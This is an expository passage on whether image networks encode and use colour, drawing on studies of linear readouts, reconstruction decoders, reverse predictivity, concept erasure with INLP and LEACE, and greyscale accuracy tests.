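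The same study trained 2,490 small networks and found that their design affects where opponent channels appear. When the second layer had few channels, almost all of them became both colour-opponent and spatially opponent, while channels in the next layer became non-opponent. Deeper networks with a very narrow second layer learned a simple opponent code in that layer. Shallower networks without the narrow layer encoded colour in a complex nonlinear way, so a linear readout would probably recover it less well.

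### A decoder for comparing transformers

*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* instead changes the activations to see how a reconstructed picture changes. Allakhverdov and colleagues worked only with transformers and used only the last layer's activations. Their decoder has four transformer blocks, followed by layers that enlarge the grid to the size of the image. They trained it to minimise squared pixel error on 115,000 photographs, with the pretrained network frozen. Before decoding, they scaled each patch's activation vector to the same length, so the decoder couldn't use the overall strength of the activations.

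SigLIP 2 gave better reconstructions than SigLIP at all four image sizes tested. The two have the same architecture, but SigLIP learned only to match images with text, while SigLIP 2 also learned to write captions, fill in hidden parts of images and produce matching representations of different views of an image. Since SigLIP 2's training added several tasks at once and used multilingual rather than English text, it's unclear from this comparison which change helped. The advantage of training on visual tasks held across a wider set of transformers. Larger input images also went with better reconstructions.

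These scores are a poor guide to colour. They measure the similarity between the CLIP or SigLIP 2 embeddings of a photograph and its reconstruction, not pixel error. CLIP's embedding of a photograph changes little when the photograph is converted to greyscale, so a reconstruction could lose all its colour and still score well.

### Swapping and removing colours in the activations

The colour experiments used pairs of photographs, each consisting of an original and a copy with its red and blue values exchanged. From 1,024 originals, Allakhverdov and colleagues fitted a matrix Q that turns the activations for each patch into those for the same patch in the swapped copy:

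f(swapped) ≈ Q f(original)

They used the same Q at every patch. When they applied it to new photographs and decoded the result, the pictures closely resembled reconstructions from photographs whose colours they had really swapped.

Swapping red and blue leaves green and the sum of red and blue unchanged, and reverses the sign of red minus blue. If the activations encode colour linearly, Q should likewise leave some directions in the activations unchanged and reverse others, so its eigenvalues (the factors by which it scales those directions) should be +1 or −1.

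The first version of Q had to preserve lengths and undo itself when applied twice. These constraints force every eigenvalue to be exactly +1 or −1, so its eigenvalues are not evidence about the network. The eigenvalues of an ordinary linear regression without these constraints are better evidence, and they still clustered near +1 and −1.

A second experiment fitted a matrix that weakens blue. In pixel space, repeating this step leaves red and green unchanged while blue fades towards zero, so the matrix's eigenvalues should be equal to 1 or smaller than 1 in size. They were, and repeated applications removed more and more blue from the reconstructions. This is a weaker test than the swap, because regression also shrinks directions it predicts badly. The pictures are also hard to judge by eye. If each step multiplies blue by 0.9, twelve steps should leave 28 per cent of it, yet the paper describes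 the result as nearly identical to removing blue completely.

The edits also illustrate the difference between weights and patterns. In the shading example, increasing the colour in a real photograph by 1 would raise channel 1 by 1 and leave channel 2 unchanged, which is the pattern (1, 0). Adding the weights (1, −1) to the activations would also lower channel 2 by 1, so the new activations would correspond to a colour increase of 2 and a shading decrease of 1. An edit meant to imitate a change in the photograph therefore needs to use the pattern, or a change learned from pairs of photographs, as Allakhverdov and colleagues did.

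### How much the edited pictures owe to the decoder

The decoder was not used to fit Q, and it was not trained with Q or the swap. The systematic change in colour must therefore come from the relation between the two sets of activations. A later conference version, *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders*, adds a check with models that describe images in words, which confirmed that the edits changed the colours of things in the pictures.

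But the decoder may hide errors in the edit. Q could predict some activations badly without affecting the picture if the decoder doesn't use them, and a decoder trained on photographs may turn slightly wrong activations into a plausible photograph. A different inversion method can give very different pictures. When *Readout Representation* (2025) reconstructed images from a large CLIP transformer by adjusting an untrained image-generating network, the results were unstable and often a single colour.

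A researcher can test Q directly, without a decoder, by comparing its predictions with the network's actual activations for the swapped photographs. The results can be reported as R² for each channel, alongside a baseline that uses the original activations as the predictions. The baseline matters because most activations may hardly change when the colours do.

The same paired photographs could show which channels of ResNet-50 respond to colour. The ear detector's activation should hardly change when red and blue are swapped, even if the dogs are mostly brown, because both photographs in a pair show the same dog. This would extend measurements of colour tuning from artificial stimuli to photographs. As with shuffled colours, though, some channels may change only because the altered photographs differ from the network's training images.

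## From readable to represented to used

A high colour score can suggest a four-step argument:

1. A linear readout predicts pixel colours on new photographs.
2. So the activations carry colour in linear form.
3. So the network represents colour as one of its features.
4. So the network uses colour to classify.

The step from the first statement to the second is the safest, because the readout's weights are the linear form. It fails if the colours reached the prediction by another route, such as an upsampler that takes the photograph as input. It also fails if the activations only identify an object, such as a banana, and the readout supplies the colour yellow. The grey-input control can detect this second failure. The other two steps need evidence beyond the readout's score.

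### Why random features make almost anything readable

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, examined the step from readable to represented. They start from an older result about random features, which are nonlinear functions of the image with randomly drawn weights, like the channels of an untrained network. Suppose the red value is a weighted average over every feature the random draw could produce:

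red(x) = average over ω of β(ω) ψ(x, ω)

Here x is the image, ω is one random set of weights, ψ(x, ω) is the feature those weights produce, and β(ω) is that feature's weight in the average. A real network has only d features, but an average over d random ones approximates the full average, much as a poll approximates an electorate. For k targets, the expected squared error of the best linear readout is at most

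k K² R² / d

where K is the largest size a feature can reach and R limits how complicated the targets are (smoother targets have a smaller R). If K is 1 and R² is 10, the limit for three colours is 30/d, which is 0.039 with 768 features and 0.0077 with 3,904. With a variance of 0.05 for each colour, R² would be at least 0.74 and 0.95. Widening the network raises the score even though nothing has taught it about colour.

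The result applies only to targets that such an average can express, and it doesn't establish how many features a real network needs. In a simulation with two numbers as targets, about 100 random features were enough for an R² close to 1.

### Organised by colour, or merely containing it

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast two kinds of representation that both allow a good readout. In one, the activations are nearly a linear function of the targets:

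activations = W × targets + constant + small remainder

They call this a linear world model of those targets. In the other case, the targets are still linearly readable, but most of the variance in the activations is unrelated to them.

Suppose a layer has three uncorrelated channels that copy red, green and blue, each with a variance of 1. A readout can recover the colours perfectly. It can still do so after 100 channels of variance 1 that are uncorrelated with colour are added, but colour then accounts for only 3/103 of the layer's variance, or about 3 per cent.

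In the simulation, networks with 1,024 features learned to output the two targets, and all had a readout score of 1.000. The targets explained 99 per cent of the activations' variance when training penalised large weights, 78 per cent when it did not, and about 20 per cent in untrained networks. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that the penalty matters because reading a target from a low-variance direction requires large weights.

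### Three diagnostics, tested on object positions

Reverse predictivity, the R² of a regression that predicts the activations from the targets, measures this share directly. A few targets can't explain more variance than the same number of the activations' leading principal components, the independent directions in which the activations vary most. Kutluozen and colleagues call the share of variance in those components the ceiling, and therefore also divide the reverse R² by it.

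Spectral concentration rescales each of the same leading components to a variance of 1, then averages the share of each component's variance that the targets explain. It tests whether the targets lie along the activations' main directions, regardless of how much variance each direction holds.

The transfer test fits a readout on images in one visual style and applies it to images in another. A readout that relies on patterns found only in the first style should fail on the second.

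Kutluozen and colleagues ran these tests on SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals, in an underwater style and a Western style. They predicted the figures' 12 position coordinates rather than pixel colours. The table compares trained and random weights, with a ridge penalty tuned for each.

| | DINOv3 trained | DINOv3 random | ResNet-50 trained | ResNet-50 random |
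|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward R² (the readout) | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Reverse R² | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Reverse R² as a share of the ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Correlation after a change of style | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

The DINOv3 results use the base-size model's 768-number summary of the whole image. With a fixed penalty instead of a tuned one, the trained network scored 0.88 forward and 0.18 in reverse, while the random network scored 0.33 and 0.02. Tuning doubled the random network's forward score because its activations had 14 to 29 times less variance than the trained network's. Without tuning, the comparison would have greatly exaggerated how much training improved the readout.

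Training multiplied DINOv3's reverse score by about eight and its forward score by 1.4. But the positions still accounted for less than a third of the variance they could have. Kutluozen and colleagues place DINOv3 between their two kinds of representation. Larger DINOv3 models gave better readouts, but position accounted for a smaller share of their variance.

The evidence for ResNet-50 is weaker. Its reverse gap of 0.105 favours the trained network, but the random network gave a slightly better readout and transferred better between styles. The random network also kept its untrained batch-normalisation averages. Kutluozen and colleagues did not estimate these averages from the test images because that would have made the control depend on data. They left ResNet-50 out of their overall counts.

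### Running the diagnostics on colours

Colour is a difficult case for reverse predictivity because it is the network's input. Kutluozen and colleagues found a reverse R² of 0.84 for raw pixels on simple drawings of one object against a plain background, and 0.17 on SVG-World. ResNet-50 scored 0.08 on the simple drawings after training and 0.39 with random weights. A high reverse score for colour could therefore just mean that a layer has stayed close to its input.

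To run the test on ResNet-50, one could pair the activations at each grid position with the average red, green and blue of the matching image cell. Regressing every activation channel on these averages gives the reverse R² for that layer. If colour explains 6 per cent of the variance and the top three principal components explain 30 per cent, colour explains a fifth of the most that any three variables could. Each layer needs its own score because the last group supplies more than half of the channels in the full stack. The scores can be compared with those for the random-weight network and for the raw pixels, averaged over the same cells.

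A second regression on brightness alone shows how much of the score comes from light and dark. Replacing red, green and blue with brightness and two colour differences leaves the total score unchanged, but replacing them with hue as an angle could change it a lot. In two of six comparisons between transformers and their random versions on simple drawings, the choice of encoding determined which had the higher reverse score.

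For spectral concentration, the researcher would regress each of the layer's top three components on the same colour averages. If the R² values were 0.90, 0.05 and 0.10, the score would be their mean, 0.35, and most of it would come from one component, perhaps brightness.

The transfer test requires images with similar colours but different content. Shuffling square pieces of photographs would keep the colours but break up the objects, so a readout that relied on recognising objects such as bananas should do worse. Kutluozen and colleagues subtracted each style's average activations before testing, and reported correlations because changing the style also changes the activations' scale. Without rescaling, DINOv3's transferred position readout had an R² of −58.8. Rescaling its output on half of the new images brought R² to 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

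Colour was tested in an earlier set of drawings, each showing one smiley face. The readout predicted the face's colour as well from a network with random weights as from trained DINOv3, with an R² above 0.85, but with random weights it failed on the colour of the small eyes. When the readout had to predict hues outside the range it was fitted on, it did worse than guessing the average with either network.

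### Representations the diagnostics undervalue

A network can encode colour faithfully and still get a low reverse score. Suppose a layer has twelve channels, each active for one twelfth of the colour wheel, and the photographs contain all hues equally often at the same brightness and strength. A readout could recover the colours with an R² of about 0.98. But a linear function of red, green and blue can explain only about 18 per cent of the variance in each channel's activity, because the channel switches on and off abruptly as hue changes. The ceiling here is also about 18 per cent, so comparing the two would show that the score is nearly as high as it can be. Kutluozen and colleagues warn more generally that their tests can give too low a score to codes that follow a curve, and suggest checking for such codes with nonlinear methods.

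Another problem is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has channels by giving them overlapping directions. A linear readout can then fail even though every feature has its own direction. For this case, Kutluozen and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, each active only occasionally.

Kutluozen and colleagues' definition is also stricter than the usual meaning of "represents". They treat it as one end of a scale and don't expect general-purpose networks to meet it. A red-green direction with 1 per cent of a layer's variance would hardly affect the reverse score, even if later layers depended on it heavily. Reverse predictivity is therefore best read as a measure of how much of a layer's variance colour explains. Testing whether later layers depend on colour requires changing the activations.

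### Removing a property from the activations

One problem listed in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is that probes find correlations in activations, not causes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues had proposed a way to test for causes in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They removed a property from a network's activations, ran the rest of the network and measured the change in its performance.

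They used BERT, a language model that predicts words. For each property, they trained a linear classifier, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until a new classifier did no better than always guessing the most common answer. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94 per cent, because it could see the word it had to predict.

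| Property removed from the last layer | Classifier's accuracy before removal | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation, 41 classes | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

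Phrase starts were easy to read, but removing them did no harm. Across six properties, the classifier's accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removal. This is direct evidence that a readable property can be unused, at least from the last layer onwards. BERT may have used phrase starts earlier, and when the word was hidden from the model, removing them from some middle layers did lower its accuracy. The last row shows why the control matters, since removing 738 of BERT's 768 directions ruins its predictions whichever ones they are.

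### Erasing colour with less damage

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every activation has zero covariance with the property. Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), removes this covariance with the linear edit that makes the smallest average squared change to the activations. It also works for continuous targets such as colours, but there the guarantee covers only squared error. For one grid position, it removes at most three directions, one for each colour channel.

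LEACE first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then finds the part that covaries with the target, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. This is equivalent to

new activations = activations − pattern × (predicted colour − average colour)

where the prediction comes from a readout without a penalty, and the pattern is the corrected version of its weights proposed by Haufe and colleagues.

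In the earlier shading example, where the channels are c + s and s, LEACE removes less than INLP does. LEACE subtracts the colour c from channel 1, which leaves the shading s in both channels. A regression version of INLP removes the direction of the regression weights, which turns both channels into s + c/2. Colour is still partly readable, so INLP needs a second round, which sets both channels to zero and destroys the shading as well.

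Removing part-of-speech information from a layer of BERT took out 360 directions with INLP and 17 with LEACE. The removal did the most damage at the sixth layer with INLP and at the eleventh with LEACE, so where BERT appeared to use parts of speech depended on the method.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) groups LEACE with SPLINCE, a later method that also works through covariances. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), SPLINCE also preserves the covariance between the activations and the labels of the main task. This could help with colour, because erasing the colour orange from the activations may also remove some of the information that identifies the fruit. RLACE, another alternative, trains a linear predictor to find the property while adjusting an edit of limited size to prevent it.

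A researcher could apply LEACE to the output of one group in ResNet-50, run the remaining layers and measure ImageNet accuracy. Receptive fields overlap, so the activations at one position may still reveal the colours of neighbouring cells, and the edit would have to remove those too. For a 3 by 3 block of cells with three colour channels, it would remove up to 27 directions. The control should remove the same number of random directions with about the same total variance, since colour may lie along directions with unusually high variance. The edit can also produce negative activations, which the later layers never received in training because each group ends with a ReLU.

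Later layers may also rebuild what the edit removed, because LEACE leaves nonlinear traces of colour. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, classifiers on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Belrose and colleagues therefore also applied LEACE at every layer in turn. In LLaMA 7B, a larger language model, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, which Belrose and colleagues attribute to damage to other features.

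### Removing colour from the photographs

Turning the photographs grey is simpler, and there are many more measurements of its effect. Burgert and colleagues used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories, and *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) followed much the same design. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

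| | Burgert and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.4% | 87.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.8% | Not tested |
| ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network | 96.1% | 89.8% |
| ViT, a transformer | 97.7% | 90.3% |
| People | 99.9% | Not tested |

Classifiers use colour, but they can still recognise broad categories fairly well without it. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) also found a modest loss on grey images, averaging 4.8 per cent across three networks. By contrast, ResNet-50 kept only 28 per cent of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues cut the photographs into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces.

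These figures probably understate the role of colour on ImageNet's 1,000 narrower classes. In Zhang and colleagues' test on these classes, VGG16 kept only 77 per cent of its accuracy when given grey images. The effect also varies greatly between classes. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) found that giving GoogLeNet grey images made no difference for electronic equipment and caused a loss of 3 per cent for wheeled vehicles, but concluded that colour is necessary for classes such as green snakes.

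*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) swapped colour channels instead. The classifier then misclassified every photograph of redbones (a reddish breed of dog) and pot pies that it had previously classified correctly, while zebras were among the least affected. Swapping channels is a harsher test than turning the image grey because it gives the dog a misleading colour.

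Jiang and colleagues warn that a drop in accuracy reflects both a network's reliance on the altered feature and the damage the alteration does to the image. When they compared blurring and distortion at similar levels of estimated damage, convolutional networks appeared to rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had concluded. Jiang and colleagues didn't make this adjustment for grey images. Training a network on grey images avoids the problem of unfamiliar input. *What's color got to do with it?* (2023) reports that face-recognition networks trained this way do about as well as those trained in colour. This shows that the task can be learned without colour, but a network trained in colour might still use it.

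Combining grey photographs with erasure narrows down the explanations.

| Accuracy on grey photographs | Accuracy after erasing colour from a layer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls more than in the control | Later layers use colour |
| Falls | Unchanged | Earlier layers have already used the colour, later layers read it nonlinearly, or grey photographs are unfamiliar |
| Unchanged | Falls more than in the control | The edit damaged features that go with colour, or the network falls back on shape when the whole image is grey |
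| Unchanged | Unchanged | Colour matters little for this task |

The network plausibly uses colour in its early layers. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* classed 40 per cent of the channels in VGG-M's first layer and 30 per cent in its second as colour-selective, and found that deeper channels tend to respond regardless of colour.

### When unused colour still matters

A colour score can be useful even if the classifier doesn't use colour, because other systems may use the same activations. Belrose and colleagues give an example involving gender. They trained a classifier to identify people's professions from BERT's activations for short biographies. Its rate of correct answers differed between women and men by 0.198 on a measure that combines all the professions. Erasing gender from the activations reduced this difference to 0.084, while overall accuracy fell only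 from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. BERT wasn't trained to predict professions, but the new classifier had used gender information present in BERT's activations.

Medical images are an obvious case where colour matters. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five medical collections, and turning the images grey substantially reduced accuracy on most of the collections that had been in colour. A hospital that put a small classifier on top of a frozen ImageNet network would need the activations to preserve the colours of stained tissue or skin, even if the original network hardly needed colour to recognise a car.
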